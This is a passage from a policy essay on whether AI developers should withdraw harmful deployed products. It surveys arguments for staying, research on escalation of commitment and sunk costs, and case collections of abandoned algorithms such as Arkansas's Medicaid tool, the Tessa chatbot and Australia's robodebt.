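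If that account is right, it weakens the claim that competition prevents a company from acting alone. But it is hard to reconcile with what Zuckerberg had written in August, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Mark Zuckerberg*, that any policy delaying American models by even a month could seriously damage American leadership. Perhaps he thinks a delay is damaging only when a government imposes it on every company, not when one company chooses it. But his argument from liability covers only the damage that a company expects to pay for, which was a fifth of the total in the chemical plant example.

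Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that the industry should develop AI "as fast as we can" (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*, 2026). Weeks earlier, he had said that developers should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, 2026). President Trump opposed a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage (TRT Haber, *Nvidia CEO'su Huang, yapay zekayı olabildiğince "hızlı" geliştirme çağrısı yaptı*).

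This dispute is about how fast to develop new models, and opposing a slowdown doesn't commit anyone to keeping a dangerous product in use. TRT Haber also reports that Huang said companies should never release a product before it is ready. 24 Chasa's *Шефът на "Антропик": Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект* reports that the mildest international agreement Amodei suggested was a ban on clearly dangerous applications, which does bear directly on withdrawal. If such a ban bound every supplier and governments enforced it, the share s would fall to almost nothing for the banned uses, and the replacement argument would no longer apply to them.

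Until then, a developer can promise to leave if its rivals do, but such a promise may be worth little. Anthropic made an earlier pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same, which Tech Trenches dismissed as a pledge the company would never have to keep. A promise that named two or three rivals and a way to check on them would be harder to dismiss.

### Exit and voice

Another argument for staying is that a developer can improve a customer's conduct from the inside. The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), distinguished between leaving an organisation that is going wrong, which he called exit, and staying to try to change it, which he called voice. He wrote mainly about customers and members, but a supplier whose customer misuses its product has the same choice.

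Voice can work without any threat if the customer doesn't realise it is doing harm or would willingly stop. The developer can then show the customer the evidence, retrain its staff or change how the system is set up. To know whether staying has achieved anything, the developer still needs a way to see whether the customer's conduct changes, such as access to logs or a right to inspect.

When the customer benefits from the harmful use, it usually has to believe that the developer might leave. Suppose the use is worth g to the customer, losing the supplier would cost it L, and it thinks the supplier will carry out its threat with probability q. The customer has a reason to change course if

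q × L > g

With g = 10 and L = 30, the customer must think the chance of losing its supplier is above one in three before it will change its mind. If a rival could make up 80% of the loss, L falls to 6, and even certainty of losing the supplier wouldn't change the customer's mind. The influence argument therefore conflicts with the replacement argument. A developer that expects a rival to replace it at once can't also expect the customer to fear its departure, though it may still be able to persuade the customer.

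Heavy commitment lowers q as well. If the customer knows that the developer has built half its business around the contract, it will treat a threat to leave as a bluff. A government customer may also respond with its own threat, as the Pentagon did when Anthropic refused its terms.

Hirschman saw that voice can become an excuse for staying. He discussed American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in the government. Their colleagues came to treat them as official dissenters, whose objections were predictable and easy to discount. The worse the policy became, the more easily such an official could argue that it would be even worse without him. A developer's safety staff, or the developer itself, could end up in the same position with a customer. Adner and Levinthal's remedy of fixed criteria and a decision date applies here too, with the criteria describing what the customer must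 change.

### Influence over the whole industry

Amodei (2026) makes a broader version of the influence argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He says that Anthropic's example pulls other companies towards safer practices, a process he calls the "Race to the Top". As evidence, he says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

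The evidence is one executive's account of his own company's effect on others, and it includes no count of the practices that spread. Thezvi suspects some recruits name a practice because they think it will help them fit in at Anthropic. He also objects that the company is racing towards both safety and more powerful AI, which isn't worthwhile if the safety standard it sets is too low. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but thezvi finds no explanation of how the company would discover this.

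Even if the Race to the Top works as Amodei describes, it is a reason to stay in the industry but gives little support for staying in a particular deployment. A developer that withdraws a dangerous product despite visible losses also sets an example that recruits could cite as a reason to join and rivals could copy.

### The business and human rights standard

The most widely recognised guidance on whether to stay with a harmful partner comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. They aren't legally binding. Under Principle 19, what a company should do depends on how it is involved in the harm:

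- A company that causes the harm should stop or prevent it.
- A company that contributes to the harm should end its contribution and use its leverage to reduce what remains. Leverage here means the ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever is causing the harm.
- A company that has not contributed, but whose products or services are directly linked to the harm through a business relationship, has to weigh whether to stay.

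The influence argument therefore applies in far fewer cases than developers might like. If a chatbot itself injures its users, the developer is causing the harm and should end it. If a customer uses a sound model for unlawful surveillance, the developer may only be linked to the harm. But the developer has arguably begun to contribute to it if it adapted the model for that purpose or kept supplying it after learning what the customer was doing.

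For companies that are only linked to the harm, the official commentary lists four considerations: the company's leverage, how crucial the relationship is to the company, how severe the abuse is, and whether ending the relationship would itself harm human rights. A company with leverage should use it, and one without should try to gain some, for example by joining with other suppliers or offering the customer an incentive. If that fails, the company should consider leaving, after credibly assessing the harm that leaving could do. A developer whose model helps a hospital treat patients would have to consider how leaving would affect those patients, as well as the abuse.

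The commentary calls a relationship crucial if it provides an essential product or service for which the company has no reasonable alternative source. This definition fits suppliers better than customers. A chip manufacturer could be crucial to an AI developer, but a large contract mostly provides money, which can also come from elsewhere. Even a crucial relationship does not entitle a company to stay indefinitely, because the more severe the abuse, the sooner the company needs to see change. While it stays, it should be able to show its efforts to reduce the harm, and it must accept the reputational, financial and legal consequences.

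The standard sets no deadline and no measure of leverage, so a developer could hold meetings with a customer for years and call them leverage. But it does put the burden on the company that stays to show what it is doing about the harm.

### Government favour and national rivalry

A developer on bad terms with a government can lose more than the contract in question. Fortune (2026) reports that American officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, after the restrictions on Anthropic's models. Officials may be more willing to hear arguments for better rules from a company they trust than from one they regard as an opponent. Keeping that trust can be a sound reason for staying if the developer can name a decision it expects to influence. But if the government's favour depends on the company never refusing anything, the company has no influence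 to protect.

One argument for staying is that withdrawal could weaken a country against a dangerous rival. In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI because the leading countries can shape the rules that govern it. If a withdrawal deprived an army of a defensive system, or the country's leading developer of the money it needs to stay ahead, it would harm people far outside the company.

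Critics question how large the threat from rivals is and how companies use it. The newsletter writer mtslive argues in *America First* that only one country can currently produce a frontier model, and asks whether the United States could therefore slow down alone. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, says that industry and national security figures increasingly invoke the "AI race" with China to resist regulation of big American technology companies.

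The argument that withdrawal would help foreign rivals needs a link between the particular deployment and the national lead. Withdrawing a companion chatbot from American teenagers doesn't give China any chips or model weights. The argument is stronger for a cyber-defence system that government agencies rely on, but the developer should first ask whether it could restrict the system or hand over to another domestic supplier.

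### Costs that fall only on the company

Developers may also reasonably fear that people will read a withdrawal as an admission of fault. Customers may lose confidence in the company's other products, and plaintiffs may point to the withdrawal in court. In the United States, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 generally bars plaintiffs from using evidence of safety measures taken after an injury to prove negligence or a defect, although courts can admit it for other purposes. But a company that keeps a product running after learning of a danger may find it harder to defend itself if the product causes another injury.

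One way to sort such reasons is to ask whether they would still count if another company received the money and the credit. Harm done by a more reckless rival would still count, and so would the danger to patients who lose a service, but a lower share price or an executive's embarrassment would not. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic told prospective investors before its stock market listing that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. A company is entitled to weigh such costs, but they fall on its owners and don't show that the public would be better off if it stayed.

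A developer may say that it needs a product's revenue to pay for safety research, and this could be true. But the revenue already counts as a benefit of staying, so the research strengthens the case only if it is worth more than it costs and would stop without this product. A developer that makes this argument should be able to name the projects it would cut if it withdrew.

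## Experiments on why people persist and what makes them stop

Developers can also stay without a good reason. Psychologists call it escalation of commitment when people continue or increase an investment after evidence that it is failing. Since the 1970s they have studied it mostly by giving people an invented business case in which stopping is the better choice, then counting how many carry on. Real companies are harder to judge because their managers may have good reasons to wait that outsiders can't see.

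### The founding experiments

*Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976) describes an experiment in which 240 business students played an executive dividing research money between two divisions of a company. Some chose which division to back, while others were told that a predecessor had chosen. Staw then told them how that division had performed since and gave them a second sum to divide. Students who had picked a division that went on to do badly gave it nearly two-thirds of the new money, more than any other group. Staw thought they were justifying themselves, since investing more let them keep believing their first choice was right.

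Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, studied the effect of past spending. They asked students to imagine buying a $100 ticket for a ski trip to Michigan and a $50 ticket for one to Wisconsin, then discovering that both trips fell on the same weekend. The students were told that they would enjoy Wisconsin more and couldn't sell or return either ticket. Of 61 students, 33 chose Michigan.

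In a second experiment, which used real money, Arkes and Blumer sold season tickets at a university theatre and randomly assigned buyers to pay the full $15 or get a discount of $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, people who had paid in full used an average of 4.1 tickets, compared with 3.3 in both discount groups. Over the last five plays the groups didn't differ significantly, so the effect had faded after about six months. Each group had fewer than twenty people, and the difference only just passed a one-sided test of significance, so this is weak evidence on its own.

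Arkes and Blumer's best-known case is closer to a company's decision. One group of students imagined running an aircraft company that was 90% of the way through a $10 million project to build a plane invisible to radar. A rival then started selling a faster, more economical plane with the same ability. Of 48 students, 41 (85%) would spend the last 10% of the money to finish. A second group faced the same rival but had spent nothing yet, and only 10 of 60 (17%) would put $1 million into the same idea. The second group might have said no because a $1 million plane sounded too cheap to be any good, so Arkes and Blumer repeated that version with a $10 million budget. Again, 10 of 60 said yes.

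Past spending may not explain all of this large gap, because the first group's plane was also 90% finished. Conlon and Garland ran five experiments that varied the amount spent and the degree of completion separately. People were much more willing to continue when the project was nearly finished, while the amount already spent had almost no effect. This is mildly reassuring for AI deployments, because a model in use is already finished, so the desire to complete it should be weaker. But that desire could return if a repair to the model always seems nearly ready.

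People who know about this tendency can exploit it. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to start building plants before opponents noticed, because with enough steel and concrete in the ground "no one in their right mind will stop us". A developer could do the same with a contested deployment by embedding it in a customer's work before anybody has reviewed it. That would create real exit costs as well as sunk costs.

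### How past spending affects judgement

Arkes and Blumer explain their results partly with prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses. In this theory, each additional dollar lost hurts less than the one before. Suppose the pain of a loss is the square root of its size in millions of dollars. If a company has lost nothing, a $50 million loss causes its managers 7.1 units of pain. If they already think of the company as $400 million down, as with the maker of the chemical plant system, their pain is 20 units, and another $50 million raises it to 21.2. The same loss adds only about a sixth as much pain, so a gamble that might recover everything looks attractive.

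Prospect theory also holds that people give too much weight to losses that are certain. Withdrawing makes some losses certain, such as refunds and lost sales, whereas staying only risks an accident. Both tendencies favour staying, but neither explains why people mind a sure loss so much. Arkes and Blumer suggest the reason is that stopping forces people to admit they wasted the money.

Past spending also seems to change what people expect. Arkes and Blumer gave the plane case to new groups and asked them to estimate the chance that the plane would succeed financially. The average estimate was 41% among those who had already invested and 34% among those who hadn't. The experiment can't show whether optimism led people to continue or they became optimistic to justify continuing.

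Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006), in *Stuck in the Past*, set out to separate these possibilities. They distinguish three ways in which a manager who launched a product might end up keeping it too long:

- The manager reads the bad news correctly but won't reverse a public decision, perhaps to avoid losing face.
- Having made the decision leads the manager to misread the news.
- The manager misreads the news because of an earlier good opinion of the product, and would do so even if someone else had launched it.

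To tell them apart, the researchers ran an experiment with managers in which they varied three things: whether a manager had taken part in the launch decision, how favourable the early information was, and how badly the product then did. They measured beliefs before and after the bad news, using a model that can be written as

new estimate = a × new evidence + b × old estimate + c × overall opinion of the product

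Here a and b reflect how reliable the new evidence and the old estimate are, respectively. Giving the old estimate some weight is sensible, but c should be zero because a general liking for the product is not evidence about, say, its market share.

The chemical plant example shows how a small bias of this kind could change a decision. Suppose the manager originally put the yearly risk at 2%, new tests suggest 10%, and both figures are equally reliable. The estimate should rise to 6%, just above the 5.7% threshold for leaving. If the manager's enthusiasm lowers the estimate by one percentage point, to 5%, the company stays, even though nobody has lied or ignored the tests.

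Biyalogorsky and colleagues also allow for a subtler distortion, in which the manager accepts the bad figure but decides that it matters less than before. A safety team might see this when a product fails a test and its managers then question whether the test was a good one. Sometimes the managers will be right, which makes the distortion hard to prove in a single case.

The experiment favoured the third explanation. Managers escalated even when they had played no part in the launch, mainly because they improperly relied on their early positive beliefs. If this is right, a company can't solve the problem only by keeping whoever approved the launch out of the decision to withdraw. The problem affects everyone who came to believe in the product, which could be nearly everyone in a company built around one model.

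### How well the findings hold up

The effect of personal responsibility has been less dependable than Staw's result suggested. Singer and Singer repeated the key condition in the mid-1980s with 96 people, who put only 46% of the money into the failing project. In *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, Białek and colleagues (2021) tried again with 365 people and found no escalation. Their participants invested more in the more promising projects.

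More recent attempts have had mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support for Staw. *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists the failure by Białek and colleagues. It also lists mixed results from two 2022 experiments by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt on whether changing who is responsible reduces escalation. In 1985, Arkes and Blumer had already found only moderate support for the idea that personal involvement strengthens the sunk cost effect.

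Against this, *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) pooled decades of research to compare the proposed causes of escalation. It found self-justification to be a powerful one, according to *The goal is attainable* (Liang, 2021). It also found that undergraduates, graduate students and working professionals escalated to a similar extent. However, a meta-analysis can only pool reported results, so its average would be too high if researchers published successes more readily than failures. This one also predates the failed attempt with 365 people, so it does not include that result.

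The evidence on sunk costs themselves is firmer. Across 98 measurements in research published up to 2013, money already spent clearly affects people's decisions, though the size of the effect depends on whether they are deciding to use something they have already bought, like the season tickets, or to spend more on something unfinished, like the plane. The effect weakens over time when people are deciding whether to use a purchase.

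A deployed AI model involves both kinds of decision. The developer has already paid for training and benefits by using the model, but it must keep paying for repairs and safeguards. The money spent on training may therefore influence its decisions less over time, while customers' growing dependence on the model raises the exit costs.

Knowing some economics doesn't reliably protect people from the sunk cost effect. Economics courses made no difference in Arkes and Blumer's experiments, and neither did familiarity with economic decisions across the 98 measurements. Relevant experience might help, though. Garland and colleagues (1990) found no sunk cost effect among petroleum geologists deciding whether to keep drilling in a field where earlier wells had come up dry. A dry well is a cost, but it is also evidence about the next well, which geologists know how to interpret. AI developers have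 much less experience of how often a near miss leads to a disaster.

Most of the evidence is about money already spent, and time already spent seems to have less influence on whether people persist. Soman (2001) reported this difference, and *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money* (2023), a replication with 821 people, confirmed it for the first of Soman's studies. Managers may therefore find it easier to write off thousands of hours of safety testing than the money the testing cost, although nobody has studied this in companies.

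### Better information, rules and new decision makers

In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) found that senior executives had a strong tendency to keep a failing new product. The researchers then tested five decision aids meant to reduce that tendency. Giving the executives better information did little, and so did asking them at launch to commit to stopping rules they had set themselves.

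Two aids worked best. In one, the executives committed at the launch to a rule the researchers had already set. In the other, somebody new decided whether to stop or continue. The new decision maker did marginally better than the rule, but neither removed the bias completely.

The later finding about beliefs fits with why better information failed, because managers who already think well of a product will also read improved reports in its favour. An executive who expects success also has no reason to write a strict rule. This is discouraging for AI developers, which mostly write their own safety rules. But the managers who must apply a company's rule often didn't write it, so it may feel to them more like one that someone else imposed, provided that they can't rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient.

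Stopping rules also seem rare in practice. Liang cites research by Sarangee and colleagues (2014) in which no product team reported using one to limit escalation.

### When results fall just short of the rule

A stopping rule can even encourage people to continue. Liang gave MBA students a case about a company that makes car valves, adapted from the one Boulding and colleagues had used. Some students approved the launch themselves and then had to decide, two years into the story, whether to keep the product. The others took over a product that someone else had launched. Liang told half of each group that the product had to hold a minimum market share, and gave the other half no minimum.

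In the first experiment, with 128 students, the minimum was 25% and the product's share had fallen to 23.75%. In the second, with 129 students, the minimum was 10% and the share was 9.5%. The shortfall was 5% of the minimum in both experiments. The table gives the percentage of students who kept the product.

| Market share and minimum | Who decided | Kept it, with a stopping rule | Kept it, with no rule |
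| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 23.75%, minimum 25% | The person who launched it | 77% | 67% |
| 23.75%, minimum 25% | A new decision maker | 69% | 36% |
| 9.5%, minimum 10% | The person who launched it | 65% | 60% |
| 9.5%, minimum 10% | A new decision maker | 56% | 25% |

The stopping rule roughly doubled the share of new decision makers who continued, but among those who had launched the product, the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. When Liang pooled both experiments, having a stopping rule and being responsible for the launch each multiplied the odds of continuing by about two and a half.

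Liang's explanation is that the minimum becomes a target. People try harder as they get close to a goal, so a manager at 23.75% thinks about the last 1.25 points and forgets that the company had hoped for far more. Students with a rule did rate the product's performance as less bad and thought the goal was easier to reach.

Another, less psychological explanation is that students given a minimum of 25% inferred that the company would be content with 25%, so 23.75% looked almost acceptable. Students given no minimum could compare the result only with the original forecast, which made it look worse. Liang's experiments can't separate the two explanations. Liang also didn't test a product that missed its minimum by a wide margin, so the experiments don't show how close to the minimum a result must be to have this effect.

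The experiments do show that people will override a rule if they can. In the second experiment, Liang told some students that the company should end the project if its share fell below 10%. When it did, more than half of those students continued. A developer whose limit is 20 serious incidents a month could expect people to argue for continuing in a month with 21. In the 1997 experiments, where a rule helped, the executives had committed themselves to it beforehand, whereas Liang's students only read theirs. That difference may explain the opposite results, but no experiment has directly compared committing to a rule with reading one.

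### When a new decision maker doesn't help

Liang's results without a rule support replacing the decision maker, which lowered the share who continued from 67% to 36% in the first experiment and from 60% to 25% in the second. This advantage largely disappeared with a near miss.

A newcomer may also treat the old investment as their own. Olivola (2018) ran eight experiments with 6,076 people, varying whether the decision maker or somebody else had borne the cost, and found that people also take other people's sunk costs into account when deciding whether to continue. Gunia and colleagues (2009) found that newcomers who feel connected to their predecessor are more likely to keep investing in the predecessor's failing project. For both reasons, a deputy promoted from the same team would be a poor choice to decide whether to withdraw, as would anyone who learns about the product mainly from the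 people who built it.

In *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017) question whether a company needs to replace the manager of a project set up as a real option, meaning that the company invests a little at first and plans to reassess before investing more. Their counterintuitive results suggest that a company may not always need a newcomer if the original manager expected a reassessment from the start. Few AI products seem to begin that way. A chatbot would qualify if its developer launched it with a decision planned after six months, rather than with a general promise to monitor it.

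The prospect of being replaced can also lead people to hide bad news. A commercial loan officer, for example, has a reason not to admit that a borrower is in trouble, because other staff may then take over the loan, which reflects badly on the officer who made it. If an AI company removed a product's manager whenever incidents passed a certain number, the manager would have a similar reason to record fewer problems as incidents, so the policy would work only if someone else counted them.

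Researchers who tested separating the first decision from the second in a working organisation found support for the practice under some conditions. This is encouraging, because much of the evidence comes from classrooms.

### Making it easier to admit failure

Another approach is to make stopping less painful for decision-makers. Simonson and Staw (1992) reasoned that managers would withdraw sooner if they knew that a bad outcome wouldn't count as proof of poor ability, or if their decisions were confidential. According to Liang, they found that reducing the need for self-justification was very effective and that a stopping rule also helped.

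Confidentiality now looks like the weaker half of that idea. In later experiments, people escalated as readily in private as in public, possibly because they had already absorbed how others would judge them. A story that Biyalogorsky and colleagues tell about a former chief executive of Eastman Kodak illustrates the other half. He counted a new product team as a success if it rightly stopped investing in its idea.

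Praise of this kind takes little effort, but it is easier to give when a team has spent six months on an idea than when the company has assured millions of users that its product is safe.

### From the laboratory to an AI company

In nearly all these experiments the product is failing commercially. A dangerous AI product may be making a great deal of money, so its managers hear good news about revenue and bad news about harm. They may keep it deployed because they misjudge the danger, as the experiments would predict, or they may judge it correctly and keep the product deployed because most of the harm would fall on other people, as in the chemical plant example. In the second case, replacing the manager, the remedy that worked best in the experiments, would achieve nothing, because a new manager with the same bonus would make the same choice.

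Most participants risked nothing of their own, and the effect can be much smaller when they do. In one experiment with real rewards, 268 people worked to earn a lottery and were then unexpectedly offered a swap for one that was better in every respect. Only 23% kept the lottery they had earned, compared with 7% of people who had received it without working. The 85% who would have finished the radar-proof plane shouldn't be taken as a forecast of what executives would do.

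The business cases also don't involve deaths or injuries. Past investment may still sway people when lives are at stake. *Wronging past rights* reports that people were more willing to continue a futile and immoral action after an investment in it. The paper mentions the CIA's interrogation programme, which cost well over $300 million and continued for years after early reports that its methods were ineffective. The programme may have continued for many other reasons, so it illustrates the idea but is weak evidence for it. The experiments matter more for an indefensible use, because they suggest that past investment can affect people's sense of what is acceptable as well as their estimates of profit.

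Companies also decide in groups, and a board could correct one manager's bias or its members could reassure each other. Bazerman and colleagues (1984) found no significant difference between individuals and groups in how much they committed to a failing venture, and Liang cites evidence that groups can escalate their commitment even when their members feel little responsibility. Having several members is therefore not enough to make a board a safeguard. It would help more if some of them had doubted the product from the beginning, since they would have no favourable early belief to protect.

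A further difference is that the students and executives usually had to approve new spending to continue, while a deployed model keeps running until somebody switches it off. Withdrawal is therefore plainly an action, which could make it more appealing, because four experiments found that people who have just received bad news want to do something about it. They escalated more when continuing was described as the action and stopping as doing nothing than when the descriptions were reversed, though the difference was modest, at about 0.37 standard deviations. But a developer has other ways to act, and adding one more filter may satisfy the urge just as well.

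Perhaps the most important difference is that the researchers knew the right answer. They wrote the cases so that stopping was better, and they chose the threshold in their fixed rule to lead to that decision. An AI company has to set its threshold without knowing what it will discover. If it sets the threshold too low, managers who obey it will withdraw useful products unnecessarily, and experiments built around failing products provide very little evidence of how often that would happen.

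Biyalogorsky and colleagues note that innovative projects tend to attract strong commitment from managers, and in that respect AI developers are likely candidates for escalation. The experiments are a good guide to a particular company only if its managers formed a favourable view of the product before the danger appeared, the evidence of danger leaves room for interpretation, and withdrawing would be better for the company as the managers themselves understand its interests. If the last condition fails, the managers need a different incentive more than a better procedure. If all three hold, the strongest candidates for a remedy are a stopping rule that the product's managers didn't write and can't waive after a near miss, and a decision maker who never believed in the product.

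## What collections of past withdrawals show

Experiments on escalation use invented cases in which stopping is the right answer. Other researchers have collected real cases in which someone stopped using an algorithm or took a product off the market. These collections are more useful than the experiments for learning who ends a deployment and how long it takes, but much less useful for judging whether ending it was right.

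In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) studied 40 campaigns against algorithms that critics considered harmful. By the time they wrote, organisations had abandoned 24 of the 40 systems. The paper defines abandonment as an organisation's decision to stop designing, developing or using a system because of the harm it does or might do.

Abandonment is broader than withdrawal because it also covers projects that an organisation drops before anyone uses them, and products that customers stop using while the developer keeps selling them. Johnson and colleagues count a system as abandoned if it ended in at least one place. PredPol, a program that predicts where crimes will happen, counts because cities such as Palo Alto dropped it, although it still had contracts with dozens of others. The 24 out of 40 is therefore not a success rate. The 40 cases are also not a random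 sample, because the researchers chose cases across many fields that had left enough public documents to reconstruct what happened.

### Six phases, from discovery to death

The campaigns tended to go through six phases, though some skipped a phase or returned to an earlier one:

1. **Discovery.** The public learns that the system exists, or that it does harm.
2. **Diagnosis.** Critics gather evidence by testing the system's outputs or requesting records of how its owner designed it.
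3. **Dissemination.** They take the evidence to the press, social media or the street.
4. **Dialogue.** The owner answers its critics, sometimes by denying everything.
5. **Decision.** The owner repairs the system, leaves it alone or gives it up, or a court or legislature bans it.
6. **Death.** The owner finds another way to do the work, and people whom the system harmed seek redress.

One of the slow cases comes from Arkansas, where human assessors had decided how many hours of home care people received under Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. The state switched to an algorithm called RUGS, which cut most people's hours, in many cases severely. The people who lost care noticed immediately, but the problem was hard to diagnose because no one in the state could explain the cuts. One person who had lost care wrote to ask the state to turn the algorithm off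 and go back to human assessment.

State officials resisted, but the people affected, their lawyers and journalists kept up the pressure, and a state court eventually invalidated the algorithm. The state gave it up after about three years, and officials then had to scramble to find a new way to allocate care. The state paid $460,000 to settle with three plaintiffs, while hundreds of others whose care the algorithm had affected received nothing. InterRAI, the organisation that developed the algorithm, didn't have to contribute to the settlement.

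Withdrawing did lead to a scramble, but this was partly because the state had given up the old process without keeping a substitute ready. Going back would presumably have been easiest when that first letter arrived.

Many owners tried repairs before giving up. A repair can be enough when the problem is that the system works badly. For example, several hundred American hospitals used a sepsis prediction tool made by Epic, which rebuilt it with different inputs after outside researchers found flaws. But critics often objected to a system's purpose, and making a surveillance tool more accurate doesn't answer that objection.

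Johnson and colleagues found that in most cases where a system had been in use, the owner didn't revisit the system's past decisions after switching it off. But an Idaho settlement restored the original care budgets of people whose benefits an algorithm had cut, and the Dutch government paid €30,000 to each family that an algorithm had falsely accused of benefits fraud. An owner shouldn't count such payments as exit costs, since it owes them whether or not it keeps the system. It may still put off withdrawing because it expects withdrawal to prompt claims.

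### Why a chatbot can go in days and a benefits system takes years

Johnson and colleagues give dated timelines for three systems. Tessa was a chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, offered to people worried about eating and body image. Pittsburgh's system predicted where crimes would happen, and Jordan's Takaful programme used an algorithm to distribute cash assistance.

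| System | Released | Discovery | Time to discovery | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tessa | February 2022 | May 2023 | 15 months | The charity announced the shutdown a week later |
| Pittsburgh policing pilot | February 2017 | October 2018 | 20 months | The city said in June 2020 that the pilot had ended, and banned the practice that September |
| Takaful | May 2019 | October 2021 | 29 months | Jordan changed what the algorithm predicts but still used it when Johnson and colleagues wrote |

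All three ran for more than a year before their problems were discovered. Tessa's withdrawal looks quick only if it is timed from May 2023, when the American broadcaster NPR reported that the charity had dismissed its helpline staff and planned to replace them with the chatbot. Five days later, an activist posted screenshots in which Tessa gave advice that could trigger an eating disorder, such as counting calories. A vice-president of the charity accused her of lying, then retracted this. Two days after the post, the charity announced that it would shut Tessa down. It had already dismissed the staff who could have taken over from the chatbot, which made even this stand-alone product harder to withdraw.

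Johnson and colleagues compared all 40 cases and found that consumer products were withdrawn faster than systems that organisations use on people who may not know about them. A chatbot's users know they are dealing with a machine, can see what it does and can stop using it, whereas someone the police check against a photo database may never find out.

Stand-alone tools were also withdrawn faster than tools that other work depended on. Removing an embedded algorithm has what the researchers call a "domino effect", because the owner must also change the procedures around it, as Arkansas had to. This supports O'Brien and colleagues' concern that developers will hesitate longer to withdraw models that more people depend on. A commercial AI model can also start as a stand-alone tool and become embedded as customers build it into their work. Johnson and colleagues advise owners to limit such dependencies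 and to budget for a backup.

Withdrawals that courts or government agencies imposed took several years and were expensive. In Idaho, the lawyers for people on Medicaid spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time to reach a settlement. Press coverage could lead to a withdrawal much faster. Oregon's human services department decided to drop a tool for screening child abuse reports about two weeks after an Associated Press investigation, though the pilot had been running for four years.

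The researchers noticed these patterns but didn't test them statistically. The factors also tend to occur together. A chatbot is usually a consumer product, works on its own, is easy for outsiders to test and produces embarrassing screenshots, while a benefits algorithm usually has none of these features. Forty cases are too few to show which factor matters most.

In 2020, British exam boards dropped an algorithm for setting students' A-level grades within about a week of announcing the results, even though many university places depended on those grades and the students hadn't chosen the system. Everyone affected knew about the algorithm and got their grades at the same time, protests followed at once, and the boards could use teachers' assessments instead. Perhaps dependence on a system delays its withdrawal mainly when the harm is hard to see or no replacement is available.

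Court cases would take longer than average even if judges worked quickly, because courts mostly deal with owners that have already refused to give up a system. An owner that gives one up when critics first complain never reaches a judgment. Johnson and colleagues found that passing a clear ban takes far less time than fighting a system under existing law, and a legislature can pass one before anyone has deployed the system. The city council of Somerville, Massachusetts, for example, banned all use of facial recognition by city employees.

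A slow withdrawal can still be timely, because a planned exit can be safer than a sudden one. But nothing in the Arkansas case suggests that the state used its three years to prepare.

### Customers leave more often than developers do

A second collection, *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), covers only governments. It identifies 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. Eighteen were subject to bans or moratoriums, mostly on facial recognition, that seem to have come before any use. Three ended during development and nine after a pilot. The other 31 were already in use.

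Researchers at the Data Justice Lab recorded what contributed to each decision. Most decisions had more than one cause, so the counts add up to more than 61.

| What contributed to the decision | Systems |
| --- | --- |
| Doubts within government about whether the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical reporting in the media | 24 |
| Legal action, including city bans | 19 |
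| Concern within government about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| A critical review by an official body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| A company's decision to stop offering the system | 3 |
| Other | 5 |

Officials' own doubts concerned whether a system worked more than twice as often as whether it was fair or respected privacy. If that holds more widely, an organisation will probably notice when a tool doesn't work, but will need outside pressure to give up one that works but harms people. Outside pressure often helped end the 31 systems already in use. Critical reporting played a part in 17 cases, and an official review or legal challenge in 18.

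Even strong outside pressure could take years to work. Australia's "robodebt" system wrongly told thousands of people that they had received too much in benefits. Michigan's unemployment agency used a similar system, MiDAS, to detect fraud. In both places, people the system flagged had to prove their innocence. Redden and colleagues found that both systems continued for years despite official reviews, press coverage and legal challenges showing that they were ruining lives. Robodebt lasted nearly four years. The first three or four of Johnson and colleagues' phases were over long before it ended, but the government had not decided to stop. This looks more like a problem of incentives than of information, because the systems harmed the people they flagged while the agencies running them were trying to recover money.

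The German state of Baden-Württemberg invited an independent review of its trial of predictive policing software, and the review informed its decision not to go ahead. The state also had less to undo than Australia did.

Only three of the 61 decisions involved a company ceasing to offer its product. In one, Clearview AI stopped selling facial recognition in Canada during an investigation by the country's privacy commissioners. Redden and colleagues were looking for systems that governments had cancelled, so the low number doesn't show that developers almost never leave first. Their collection is mostly about customers, as is much of Johnson and colleagues'.

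A developer can keep offering a product after one customer drops it, so a dangerous product disappears only if every customer drops it or the developer withdraws it. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, the software's maker renamed itself Geolitica and dropped "predictive policing" from its slogan, according to Johnson and colleagues. SoundThinking, another police technology company, later acquired some of Geolitica's intellectual property and still maintains versions of the software. For the public, this resembles a rival taking over, except that the same product continues with different customers.

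### Endings that leave no public trace

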